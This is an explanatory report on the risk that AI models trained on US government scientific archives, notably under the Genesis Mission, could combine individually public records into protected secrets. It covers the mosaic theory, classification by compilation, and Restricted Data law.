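# Dual-use leakage from AI models trained on government scientific archives

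## What are government scientific archives, and how is AI being trained on them?

Government scientific archives are the records that states keep of research they have funded, including laboratory reports, test results, computer simulations, measurements of materials, and genetic sequences. In the United States, the Department of Energy keeps the central collection on nuclear science. The department oversees 17 national laboratories and descends from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Since November 2025, it has led the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that is preparing such records for training AI models. Some of the records contain dual-use knowledge, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. Dual-use leakage happens when a model trained on the records outputs dual-use knowledge that the state meant to protect.

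An invented case shows how that could happen without anyone releasing a secret. In 1968 a laboratory publishes a study of how a certain alloy ages. In 1983 a different laboratory publishes a catalogue of its furnaces, including the size of part each can take. In 1997 a safety office releases an accident summary that mentions which building used the alloy. An official checks each document before release and correctly finds nothing secret in it. But someone who reads all three can work out what the building made, which is secret. This is the mosaic effect, in which separately harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive when combined.

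One defence against the mosaic effect has always been the effort of gathering and reading scattered documents. The three documents were in three cities, and hardly anyone had a reason to read them all. A model can be trained on the entire archive, and the person who later questions it need not know that any of the three documents exists. Experiments must determine how well current models combine such information, and the amount they could combine depends on what the archives contain.

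### What the archives hold

The Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI) is the Energy Department's library. It grew out of a 1947 effort to make as much of the Manhattan Project's research public as possible. OSTI collects both classified and unclassified results from the laboratories and universities that the department funds.

According to OSTI's *FAQs*, its public website, OSTI.GOV, contains 4 million records dating from the 1940s to the present. Journal articles account for 1.8 million of them. The rest include technical reports, conference papers, patents, theses, datasets, software and video, on subjects including biology, medicine, materials, fission and national defence.

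For many of its four million records, the site has only a citation, sometimes because of copyright and sometimes because nobody has yet digitised the paper original. When the site opened, with nearly 3 million records, OSTI counted a little over 445,000 full-text documents funded by the department. A model learns much less from a title and abstract than from the full report, so the number of records overstates how much a model could learn from the public site. Where the full text is available, though, it can be richer than the published literature, because technical reports, as OSTI describes them, may give more experimental detail than journal papers.

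Anyone may read, download and analyse the material on the site, although its acceptable-use policy slows bulk copying by forbidding excessive requests, with exemptions granted case by case. The site is only the open part of a larger collection. In its guidance to the laboratories, OSTI (2024) also asks for technical reports that carry access restrictions.

OSTI mostly handles documents. The best public inventory of the government's other holdings is a Department of Energy planning paper, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, because each proposal in it includes a paragraph on the data the department already has. The department has records of nuclear weapon tests and classified experiments. It also has more than thirty years of operating data from plants that process nuclear waste, and it intends to train a model on them. Its other holdings include very large materials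 datasets, along with the X-ray and neutron facilities that produce more of them, and the genomic work of the Joint Genome Institute at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

Other agencies have since added their archives to the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. The summer 2026 list includes more than 150 petabytes of NASA research and mission data, as well as military veterans' health records with one of the world's largest genomic datasets attached.

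Training a model on numbers and sequences carries a different risk from training it on prose. A report can reveal only what its writer knew or what a reader can deduce from it. A model trained on a materials database predicts the properties of substances that nobody has measured, which is why laboratories build such models. Because the database has no sentences, checking the training data for forbidden ones will not help much if the state protects some of those properties.

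### The categories a record can fall into

American law and policy sort government records by who may see them. The broadest secret category is classified national security information. An authorized official marks a record Confidential, Secret or Top Secret after deciding that its disclosure could damage national security. The president sets the rules for classification by executive order, and a later president can change them.

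Congress created a separate category, Restricted Data, for nuclear matters. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials that go into them, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Information on these subjects is classified from the moment it exists, without an official having to decide, a principle that lawyers call "born secret". It stays classified until the government removes it from the category.

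Controlled unclassified information comes below these. Some law or policy limits its handling or release. It includes export-controlled technical data, medical records, and many details about the security of nuclear sites. Everything else is public, either because no restriction ever applied or because the record has passed a declassification review, the official check on whether a classified record may be released.

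The classification system developed around documents with markings at the top of each page, but a trained model has no pages to mark. Restricted Data is an especially awkward category for AI because it applies to information regardless of the document it appears in. A sentence about weapon design can be Restricted Data no matter who wrote it or what they had read. Arguably, so can a sentence produced by a model trained only on public reports.

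### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Engineers can connect an archive to a language model in several ways, and the choice decides which things can go wrong.

Pretraining is the first, broad training of a model on a large corpus. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and each error slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Afterwards the model runs without the corpus. No index links a report to the weights it influenced, so an official who discovers that a record should never have been released cannot simply delete it from the model. Anyone who copies the weights also copies whatever information they hold. The model may reproduce text or facts from its training data, which is called memorisation. It may also infer a fact from evidence spread over many training documents, with none of them in the prompt, which is called out-of-context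 reasoning.

Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It works the same way as pretraining, and what the model learns is just as hard to remove. But the material is more concentrated, and developers often train on it several times, which makes memorisation more likely. A fine-tuning set may, however, be small enough for people to read before they use it, unlike a pretraining corpus.

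Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches the archive and places relevant passages in the prompt. The records stay in a database, where an administrator can set different permissions for each user and delete a document so that the system can no longer use it. This makes retrieval the easiest arrangement to control for an archive of mixed sensitivity. However, a capable model can combine passages from several reports to produce something more sensitive than any one of them, and a permission check that looks at one document at a time would not catch this.

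Public examples of each approach predate the Genesis Mission. In 2021 Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues, from a group centred on Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, described NukeLM, a language model for the nuclear field. They continued pretraining existing BERT-type models, which classify text rather than write it, on 1.5 million abstracts from OSTI. They then fine-tuned the result to sort research articles, first by whether an article concerned the nuclear fuel cycle and then by subject. The extra pretraining improved both kinds of sorting. NukeLM could leak very little because it was small, trained on abstracts and built to produce labels. But it showed that OSTI's public catalogue works as a training corpus and that a national laboratory had used it as one by 2021.

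Los Alamos National Laboratory's National Security Research Center, which looks after the laboratory's classified library, has been digitising the collection and building search tools for cleared staff. The documents stay inside the classified system, and staff search them there.

The veterans' records are a third case, and the largest in volume. The Department of Veterans Affairs has worked with the Energy Department since 2016, and copies of its clinical and genomic data sit in a secure enclave at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which has access to the Frontier supercomputer. The Department of Energy reports that the partnership has produced models pretrained on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text (a token is a word or part of one). So the government has already pretrained models on restricted records at scale, in a closed setting. It is harder to determine whether the weights of such a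 model could safely leave the enclave.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort with the Manhattan Project and describes federal scientific datasets as the world's largest collection of their kind. The plan is to train scientific foundation models (large, general models that others then adapt) on these datasets and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Secretary of Energy is to run a single platform for this work, with supercomputers, models, datasets and robotic laboratories.

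The order gave the Secretary 120 days, until late March 2026, to choose a first set of data and model assets and to arrange to digitise them and track where each came from. By the same date, the Secretary also had to produce a plan for bringing in datasets from other agencies, universities and approved companies, "with appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures".

The order requires the platform to meet the applicable classification, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards. Outside collaborators who use datasets, models or computers must comply with classification, privacy and export-control rules, and the Secretary must set up vetting for everyone who seeks access.

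These rules govern who gets access. The order does not say how to decide what a model may reveal after training on records that were each properly open, nor does it provide for reviewing a collection as a whole before training. It leaves those matters to existing classification law, which addresses combined information to some extent. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, saw the order as a timely chance to modernise oversight of dual-use concerns, which implies that the order had not done so.

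The department has since published more detail. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*, a fact sheet of April 2026, covers data from the department and from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The team is to turn experimental, simulation, production and operational data into material that AI can use, and to attach fine-grained access controls, audit trails and a record of origin. A companion sheet, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, lists what will be built from the data: frontier reasoning models tuned for the department and the NNSA, specialised models for materials, chemistry, physics and biology, and a secure repository for them all. The American Science Cloud and a consortium called ModCon do much of the preparatory work. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy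 Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, the American Science Cloud is to let laboratories, industry and research partners curate and apply the department's data, and ModCon is to build models on it.

If the team attaches a record of origin to every dataset, anyone who later discovers that a dataset was released by mistake can at least identify which models were trained on it.

### Eight decades of nuclear records

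The order also asked for a list of at least 20 national challenges. In February 2026 the department published 26, as Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported. They range from cheaper buildings to particle physics, and eight of them depend on the NNSA's work. One of the eight, "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research", is about the archive.

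The Department of Energy says the country has a huge store of records from classified experiments and weapon tests, along with unclassified nuclear science, going back more than eighty years. Much of it exists only as handwritten notes, print or photographs, without adequate labels, and some of the paper is at risk of decay. The department proposes a software pipeline that would read the scanned text, interpret images and drawings, extract the information and reconstruct three-dimensional shapes, turning old reports into "searchable, simulation-ready datasets". The pipeline would also link each record to the outcomes of historic tests. The results would go into one secure central archive, with common standards for describing records and a triage system to put the most valuable ones first. Access controls would have to "function across classification levels".

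There is a good case for doing this. Paper rots, the people who can interpret it retire, and the old results are irreplaceable because the United States maintains its weapons without explosive nuclear tests. The department expects the pipeline to cut cataloguing labour by a factor of ten. It plans to rely on the NNSA's secure computers and classification experts, and it does not propose anywhere in the challenge to give the archive to the public or to train a public model on it.

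Still, the project would remove several accidental protections. People cannot search boxes of photographs remotely or copy a warehouse of records overnight. The links between records would be new information, since no original report contains them, and making them is more or less what the person with three documents on the desk was doing. The records most valuable to weapon scientists are probably also among the most sensitive, and triage would bring those in first. Because the system would hold both classified and unclassified material, keeping them separate would depend heavily on accurate labels. The department says many of the records are inadequately labelled today, and automated processes will do much of the new labelling. A wrong label in the central archive would affect every tool that draws on it, whereas one on paper affects only the people who open the folder.

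It is not entirely clear what became of the plan. On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy posted a longer list on its Genesis page, drawn up with more than fifteen agencies, but none of the 33 challenges has that title. The closest match, "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes", appears to merge two of the other February challenges, on experimental facilities and on the handover from weapon design to production. It also covers part of the archive's purpose. AI agents would use "historical and acquired nuclear-stockpile relevant information" to help with design choices, plan production and evaluate the stockpile, while weapon professionals would remain responsible for the important technical judgements.

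The Department of Energy therefore still intends to use the old records. However, the nuclear challenges on the new list include nothing equivalent to the digitisation pipeline, the central archive or the controls for handling its records across classification levels. A separate challenge on detecting weapons programmes abroad does call for data governance and for tools that work in both classified and unclassified settings. The change of headings does not show that the scanning has stopped, but the most specific public commitment to controls on the historic archive is now in a superseded document.

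### How far the work has got

The Department of Energy chose its first 278 Genesis projects in July 2026, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 and national laboratories 87. Companies lead only 19, but 157 companies take part in some way. Every team gets access to the Genesis platform. A further round in October brought the first-year total to 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team in that round will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models on it, and another will design enzymes by computer. Others work on fusion, microchips and geothermal reservoirs.

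The figure of 297 is a poor measure of how much archival material has gone into models, because many of these projects produce new data or automate an experiment and need no old reports. The programme's director, Darío Gil, gave a better indication when he told Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, that "a huge amount of effort" is still needed to make existing datasets ready for AI. Gil called the mission a decade-long endeavour and said that money limits it.

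Around fifteen agencies have nonetheless committed more than $5 billion, and industry has promised $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion budget for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would cap Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million. The slow start is an advantage for preventing leakage, because most decisions about what to put into the models, and how to review it first, are probably still to come.

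Other governments have similar plans, though the best-known ones do not involve weapons archives. The European Commission's RAISE initiative, which began as a pilot in late 2025, pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. The British government has promised to create a National Data Library and to open selected public datasets to AI developers. In nuclear science, the International Atomic Energy Agency runs a counterpart to OSTI's public site. It has indexed the world's civil nuclear literature since 1970, with contributions from its member states. A good part of the open record is therefore outside any one country's control, regardless of what the US government decides about its own records.

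The American plan most relevant to dual-use leakage is a family of open-weight science models, whose weights anyone can download and run, announced by the Department of Energy in August 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) said it aims to rally scientists and AI developers around shared infrastructure. FedScoop's *Energy Department wants to create science-specific AI models* quoted Gil describing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, as "an open model trained on the real work of the national laboratories". The department sought partners to contribute scientific datasets for pretraining and expertise in fine-tuning.

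Releasing a model's weights openly removes most of the controls that the executive order relies on. Users can download the weights without being vetted, and the publisher cannot recall them. The Department of Energy leaves each institution that uses the model to design and enforce its own controls on the work, so a user who wants no controls can work without them.

The remaining safeguard is the choice of training material. *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) says that the laboratories will supply "reviewed scientific materials" and that Arcee AI, the company building the model, will curate the training data itself. If the review follows ordinary release practice, it assesses documents one at a time, and the alloy study, the furnace catalogue and the accident summary would each have passed.

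## When can unclassified facts add up to a secret?

American law provides for cases like the alloy study, the furnace catalogue and the accident summary. Under the rule of classification by compilation, an official may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new and sensitive. Courts have accepted a looser version of the idea since the 1970s, and nuclear law contains a stricter one. Officials and judges developed these rules for documents that people read, and it is uncertain how far they apply to a trained model.

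### The compilation rule

The rule is section 1.7(e) of the presidential order on classified national security information, which President Obama signed in December 2009 and Presidents Trump and Biden kept. In the text of the Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a compilation of individually unclassified items qualifies if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that satisfies two conditions:

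1. The association meets the order's standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not otherwise reveal it.

The first condition includes the order's other requirements for classification. An official with classification authority has to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. The information has to concern one of eight subjects, among them weapons of mass destruction, the safeguarding of nuclear materials, and scientific matters relating to national security. The US government also has to own, produce or control the information.

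In the invented case, the association is the link between a building and what it made. None of the three documents states that link, so the second condition is met. If an official can describe the harm from disclosing it, they can classify a folder containing all three documents, while each document remains publicly available on its own.

A graduate student who photocopies the same three documents has an identical folder, but the order does not cover it because the government does not control the student's copies. Withdrawing one of the documents is not a practical option either. An agency can reclassify a record it has declassified and released only if the agency head approves in writing, document by document, and the agency can recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it. An agency could not meet the recovery condition for a report that libraries have held since 1968.

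Section 1.7(e) is mainly useful before material leaves government control. A training corpus is a collection, and if an agency assembles it, the government controls it. Nothing in the section would stop an official from classifying a corpus made entirely of open reports. But the rule permits classification without requiring it, and someone has to notice an association between the reports before anyone can decide whether it is sensitive.

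Under the order, a contractor or grantee who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Universities lead more than half of the first Genesis projects, and their researchers would presumably have this duty if a model gave them such information.

Government lawyers separate this rule from a broader one. The Department of Justice's *National Security Classification And Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act* is a set of training slides for staff who handle public requests for records. (The Freedom of Information Act, or FOIA, gives anyone a right to request federal records, and Exemption 1 lets agencies withhold properly classified ones.) In the slides' example of compilation, an intern named Ignacio gathers unclassified data on terrorism into one report, and Ignacio's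 superiors notice that the arrangement exposes a trend. A second example illustrates the broader rule. A FOIA officer named Faisal is about to release a log of tracking numbers, which contain dates and place abbreviations. The log reveals nothing sensitive, even as a whole, but Faisal realises that a citizen could combine it with information that is already public to complete a damaging picture.

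The slides call the argument for withholding Faisal's log the mosaic theory. According to the slides, the compilation rule comes from the executive order, while the mosaic theory is based on court decisions. The difference matters for an archive because a reviewer can examine the whole collection in Ignacio's case, but in Faisal's case some of the pieces are outside the archive and the reviewer may never have seen them.

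### Splitting a secret in two

The condition that no single item reveals the association can be stated exactly. Suppose a secret S is either 0 or 1. Someone tosses a fair coin and records the result, 0 or 1, as A. If S is 0, they make B a copy of A, and if S is 1, they make B the opposite of A. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about S, but anyone who has both can recover it by checking whether they differ, which computer scientists write as S = A xor B.

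| A | B | S = A xor B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

A reader who knows only that A is 0 is left with the first two rows and no reason to favour either. The same goes for B, which is also a fair coin on its own. In the notation of information theory, I(S;A) = 0 and I(S;B) = 0, while I(S;A,B) = H(S), which means that A and B together determine the secret even though neither alone gives any information about it.

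Two reviewers who separately approve A and B have made no mistake. Better training or more time would not help them, because neither A nor B reveals the secret on its own.

Comparing documents two at a time would catch a secret split across two of them, but there are too many pairs to check. A collection of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a million documents make about 500 billion. At one minute per pair and 2,000 working hours a year, a single reviewer would need around four million years. The four million records on OSTI's public site make about 8 trillion pairs. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because a secret can also be split across three documents. If S = A xor B xor C, and A and B are separate coin tosses, a reader with any two of the three pieces learns nothing about S. A million documents make about 167 quadrillion triples.

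These figures overstate the practical problem. Most pairs of documents are unrelated, and real reports are rarely as uninformative on their own as a coin toss. A reviewer who knows the secrets can also search only for documents that bear on them, which greatly shrinks the search. This approach fails when nobody has thought of the association, or when half of it is in a foreign journal that the reviewer does not have. In those cases, even the best reviewers cannot determine whether the collection is safe by reviewing each document separately.

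### How the courts accepted the mosaic theory

The legal argument began with Victor Marchetti, who spent almost fourteen years at the CIA and signed a promise not to divulge classified information. In 1972 the government sued to make him submit any writing about intelligence for approval before publication. In *United States v. Marchetti*, Haynsworth (1972) upheld the requirement only for classified information. The opinion gives a practical reason for judges to leave classification decisions alone: the significance of one item may depend on knowing many others. Information that seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to someone with a broad view of the scene.

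Later courts quoted that passage so often that its original context is easy to miss. Haynsworth was explaining why judges are poorly placed to second-guess a classification, in a case about material that was already classified. In the same opinion, he wrote that the First Amendment rules out such restraints on unclassified information, and that Marchetti could republish whatever was already public. Craven, one of the three judges, favored less deference. He was willing to presume that a classification is reasonable and to put the burden on the challenger, but he would not accept a flat rule that courts may never review one.

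The mosaic comparison appeared six years later, in a case brought by twenty-seven people and organisations who had opposed the Vietnam War. They sued over two National Security Agency programmes that had intercepted international messages. In total, the agency's watchlists had included about 1,200 Americans. The government refused to say whether it had intercepted any particular plaintiff's messages, and claimed the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court when disclosing it would endanger national security. The plaintiffs replied that a simple yes or no could hardly reveal how the agency worked.

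In *Halkin v. Helms*, Robb (1978) called that argument naive. He explained that if a foreign organisation had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs, and learned whose messages the agency had acquired and whose it had not, it could work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb wrote that intelligence work in the computer age was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger affairs. The court upheld the privilege for both programmes, including one about which the trial judge had thought too much was already public.

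The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a FOIA case about MKULTRA, the CIA's research programme on brainwashing and interrogation. The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and their institutions. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, and that a statute allowed the CIA's director to protect their identities. A university's name does not identify a researcher by itself, but someone who knew the project and learned where the research took place could often deduce who had done it. The Court therefore allowed the director to withhold such "superficially innocuous information" as well. It said the director's judgement deserved "great deference" because the director, unlike a judge, knew the whole picture.

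In *Halkin* and *Sims*, the judges more or less named the missing pieces and explained who would have them, so a reader can follow the whole inference. Later decisions have sometimes relied on much less explanation. The Department of Justice's *ACLU v. CIA* (2022) summarises an appeal in which the court compared minor details of intelligence to jigsaw pieces, each of which may help fit others together. The court accepted the CIA's wish not to have its name connected with activities at a specific time and place. It also found no basis in the record for the trial judge's view that the information was too old to stay classified. Age alone will therefore not necessarily defeat such a claim about the old material that makes up a good part of any government archive.

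### Pozen's objection and the government's reply

David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the mosaic theory as a Yale law student, in a 2005 note for the *Yale Law Journal*. Agencies had begun to assert the theory more aggressively after the September 2001 attacks. According to the abstract in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, Pozen thought the theory "essentially valid" but objected that agencies applied it in unfalsifiable ways, which invited abuse and let them withhold too much. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, Pozen added that every national security case is fundamentally a mosaic case, and that FOIA requesters had defeated the theory once.

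For any document A and any secret S, there is always some B, namely A xor S, that would reveal the secret when combined with A. Every document, even a bus timetable, could therefore be part of some mosaic. Saying that a document could help reveal a secret is informative only if B really exists and an adversary could get hold of it. An agency that says only that a detail "may" help to complete a picture has not shown this. Jaffer (2010) draws a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*. The theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world, but lawyers usually offer it as an argument for doing something.

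Judges could in principle insist on seeing B, but one study suggests they rarely demand much from agencies. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) examined how courts handled Exemption 1 claims when the government's written justification fell below the legal standard. Courts still upheld the claims 76.2% of the time, and the quality of the submission made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. Only some of these classification claims were mosaic claims, but the results show how difficult it is for a requester to win. Perlin proposes making agencies report a probability of harm, which would at least commit them to a specific estimate.

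The government replies that a court has no good way to check, because weighing the danger of a disclosure requires knowing what adversaries already have, which officials know and judges do not. The Department of Justice slides quote a ruling that an agency needs little "beyond a plausible assertion that information is properly classified". The department's separate guide to Exemption 1 cites decisions holding that any prediction of harm is speculative to some extent, and that demanding proof of actual harm would be judicial "overstepping". The Supreme Court gave another reason in *Sims*. Explaining why a document is sensitive can itself inform a foreign service, because an agency that names B shows everyone where to look.

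That last argument is a strong reason not to explain the claim publicly, but a weaker reason not to explain it to a judge. Federal judges can examine records behind closed doors, without the requester present, and an agency could name B there. Even so, according to the Justice Department's own slides, courts generally do not inquire in detail. The government seems right that outsiders cannot judge a mosaic claim from the document alone, but Pozen complains of the same thing.

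In a 1982 article, William Webster, then the FBI's director, described a test called "Operation Mosaic", according to Judge Williams's opinion in the D.C. Circuit case *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019). The test concerned what people could learn by combining seemingly innocuous information that the bureau had released under FOIA. The suit sought records of the FBI's thinking about mosaic theory. The FBI had said that certain numbered files were either irrelevant to the request or destroyed. The appeals court reversed a ruling in the bureau's favour because the bureau had not properly explained how it reached that and other conclusions.

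A more recent experiment shows what a fair test has to separate. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, invented sixteen companies, wrote public records for each, and set 128 questions about their private affairs. Six readers, four of them language models, tried to answer from the records. The usual score is the share of answers that match the private truth. Al Ameen breaks that score into parts:

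Acc = L × RA + G

Here L is the share of answers that the record supports, RA is how often the reader gets those answers right, and G is the share of all answers that the reader got right by luck, without support in the record. For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six readers ever gave a correct answer. Always giving the most common answer, without reading anything, was correct in 479 of 1,842 cells (each cell is one question about one company), which was most of the score that any reader achieved.

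A person who holds only A and guesses S will be right half the time if both values are equally likely. So if a model correctly states something an agency wants to protect, that does not prove the archive leaked it. Investigators would need to know whether the model is right more often with the documents than without them. The companies are synthetic, and the method is meant for measuring exposure rather than litigating it, but a similar comparison would provide a way to test a mosaic claim, which holds that unclassified facts together reveal a secret.

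### Open data and chemical accidents

Outside the classification system, federal open-data policy requires agencies to consider the "mosaic effect" before they publish. Under the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-13-13, issued in May 2013, agencies that plan to publish potentially sensitive data must consider whether someone could combine it with other public data, from any source, to identify a person or create a security problem. Memorandum M-25-05 of January 2025 implements the open-data provisions that Congress passed in 2018, which cover the same risk to privacy and security. In effect, an agency must look for other public data that could make its own release harmful, and the memoranda do not narrow that search. They apply to datasets that an agency is about to publish and were not designed for a corpus that is already entirely public.

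The Clean Air Act required chemical plants and other facilities that handle dangerous substances to file plans describing how a worst-case accident would affect the surrounding area. The Environmental Protection Agency meant to put the plans online so that neighbours could read them. Security officials objected that a searchable national collection would let someone compare thousands of sites and choose a target. Congress stopped online release of the worst-case scenarios with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act of 1999. Regulations issued in 2000 let anyone read the plans on paper in federal reading rooms, for up to ten facilities a month. Readers could take notes but not make copies.

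This arrangement leaves the individual facts open but makes the collection slow to assemble. At ten a month, one person would need more than a century to get through the roughly 15,000 facilities that had filed. The arrangement tries to regulate compilation directly, without treating any single plan as a secret. But the monthly limit works only by slowing people down, so it would protect nothing once a model trained on the full set could answer questions about all of it at once.

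### The born-secret rule

A stricter law covers information about nuclear weapons. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that nobody could find a workable line between the two, and the final Act put nearly everything into a new category called Restricted Data. The 1954 Act that replaced it kept the category, but the government has since declassified much of what it once covered.

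Unlike information classified under the executive order, Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it and the government doesn't own it. A private citizen who works out a weapon principle alone at home has created Restricted Data.

The rationale was that a discovery might be too important to leave uncontrolled until an official had read about it. Quist gives an example from 1940, before the law existed, when American scientists voluntarily withheld a measurement of how carbon behaves in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and abandoned a material that would have worked. Publishing the American result might have changed the direction of their programme. The example supports the government's view that small facts can matter, though it concerns one important result rather than a combination of trivial ones.

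The born-secret rule covers combined information without most of the limits on section 1.7(e). Under the executive order, an official may classify a compilation that the government controls. Under the Atomic Energy Act, if three public facts together amount to a statement about weapon design that the government has not declassified, that statement is already Restricted Data, no matter who combined the facts or whether anyone in the government has noticed.

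The government made a compilation argument in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and used open sources to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. The Department of Energy sued to stop publication. The government conceded that the nuclear science was publicly available. *AI "Born Secret"?*, by Zhang and Henderson, quotes its argument that the danger lay in "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another".

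Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction, with some apprehension, and the magazine appealed. In September 1979, while the appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter that covered similar ground, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* ran the article that November. So the best-known application of the born-secret rule to public information is a temporary order from one trial judge, which does not bind other courts, and no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows it. The case also shows a practical weakness in the rule, because an injunction that had stopped one magazine for about six months became pointless as soon as somebody else published.

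### Could a model be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson of Princeton argue that the Atomic Energy Act could apply to AI. They reason that a model that wrote out how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data even if it had seen only public documents, and they rate the chance that a court would find liability as high. The Act also lets officials act earlier. They could subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction against anyone "about to" break the law.

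Zhang and Henderson's argument about weights depends on whether the developer releases them. If a company keeps a model on its own servers and can block dangerous answers, perhaps only an offending output is Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, and users can retrieve the protected information from them, the weights may have been born secret when training put the information there. Zhang and Henderson suggest that this status might apply to the whole model or only to the weights responsible for the nuclear information. The narrower version has little practical use so far because nobody can reliably identify those weights.

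The second argument bears on Genesis-Science-1, the Energy Department's planned open-weight model. If Zhang and Henderson are right, reviewing each training document is not enough to establish that publishing the model is lawful. Every document could be properly unclassified and the weights could still contain Restricted Data, just as A and B can each be harmless when their combination is not. The department is in an unusual position because it sponsors the model and also has the power to declassify Restricted Data. A private developer that trained the same model on the same open reports would not have that power.

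There are good reasons to doubt that a court would go this far, most obviously free speech. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War, and put a heavy burden on the government to justify blocking publication. The government avoided that burden in *Marchetti* partly because Marchetti had signed a secrecy agreement and learned the secrets at work. A developer who trains on public reports has signed no such agreement. The government could answer that Haynsworth protected only unclassified information, and that Restricted Data is classified by definition. But that answer would let Congress strip protection from any combination of public facts by defining it as secret in advance. The *Progressive* appeal might have settled whether Congress can do that.

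Intent is another obstacle. The criminal provisions on communicating Restricted Data apply to someone who acts "with intent to injure" the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it. A laboratory that releases a model to help chemists is unlikely to intend injury. "Reason to believe" is easier to prove, and Zhang and Henderson point out that Judge Warren largely assumed it once the government had shown the information could do harm. They add that AI companies have made it easier still to prove by warning publicly that their models may soon pose nuclear, chemical and biological risks. But a developer can know that models in general may be dangerous without knowing that a particular set of weights contains a particular secret. In the xor case, the developer could read every training document carefully and still not discover the secret.

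Prosecuting someone over a model's answer could also reveal that the answer was right, a problem the *Sims* Court raised in another setting. People can get models to make many claims about nuclear weapons, and much of what the models produce is wrong. To prove that an output is Restricted Data, the government has to show that it fits the legal definition, so a public case would strongly suggest that the output was accurate. Agencies may well prefer to handle such cases quietly.

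Zhang and Henderson cite no court decision that applies the Act to an AI model, so their reading is a prediction based on an old statute and one unfinished case. The prediction is plausible for an output that plainly describes a weapon, but it seems much more speculative for weights that would yield a secret only after skilled questioning. Because a small developer cannot easily find out whether a release would be legal, Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a process for testing models before release. They also point out that the Act may override state laws on nuclear risks from AI, including parts of a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for mass casualties. Finally, they question whether restricting information is still the right tool if ordinary people will soon have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

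### Rules written for files

The government's classification procedures assume that people can identify the records they used. Under Executive Order 13526, someone who extracts or summarises classified information must carry the markings over to the new document. If there are several sources, they must apply the longest period of secrecy among them and attach a list of the sources. An analyst working from three folders can do that, but a model trained on a classified archive produces text without any account of which records influenced it, so its user has no sources to list. The cautious approach is to treat every output as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive record in the training set, but that would make the model useless to anyone with a lower clearance.

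Feldman, in *The Collection Fallacy* (2026), works through the same mismatch in a neighbouring area of law, the rules on what intelligence agencies may do with information about Americans. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on foundation models. An agency that buys a finished model has not "collected" its training data, provided that it cannot get at that data in its original form. But if the agency trains the model further on protected information, it must follow its existing rules on using, querying, retaining and sharing that information. Feldman takes the Defense Department's version of those rules and tries to apply them to a set of weights:

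- Retention: the department may keep unevaluated information about Americans for at most five years. If one document in a training set reaches its limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model, because it cannot remove that document's influence without retraining.
- Dissemination: people may receive only what they need and have approval to see. An agency can send someone fewer files, but it cannot send someone less of a model, so each user might need permission to see the entire training set.
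- Querying: an analyst must justify each search of the data. The guidance extends this to prompts, although a prompt does not look anything up.

Feldman expects agencies to respond by not training models at all. Instead, they would buy commercial models that they cannot inspect, or use retrieval, which keeps the records in a database where the old rules still make sense. Retrieval may be a reasonable choice for a mixed archive, though Feldman sees it as a loss because it can be slower and less fluent than a model trained for the job.

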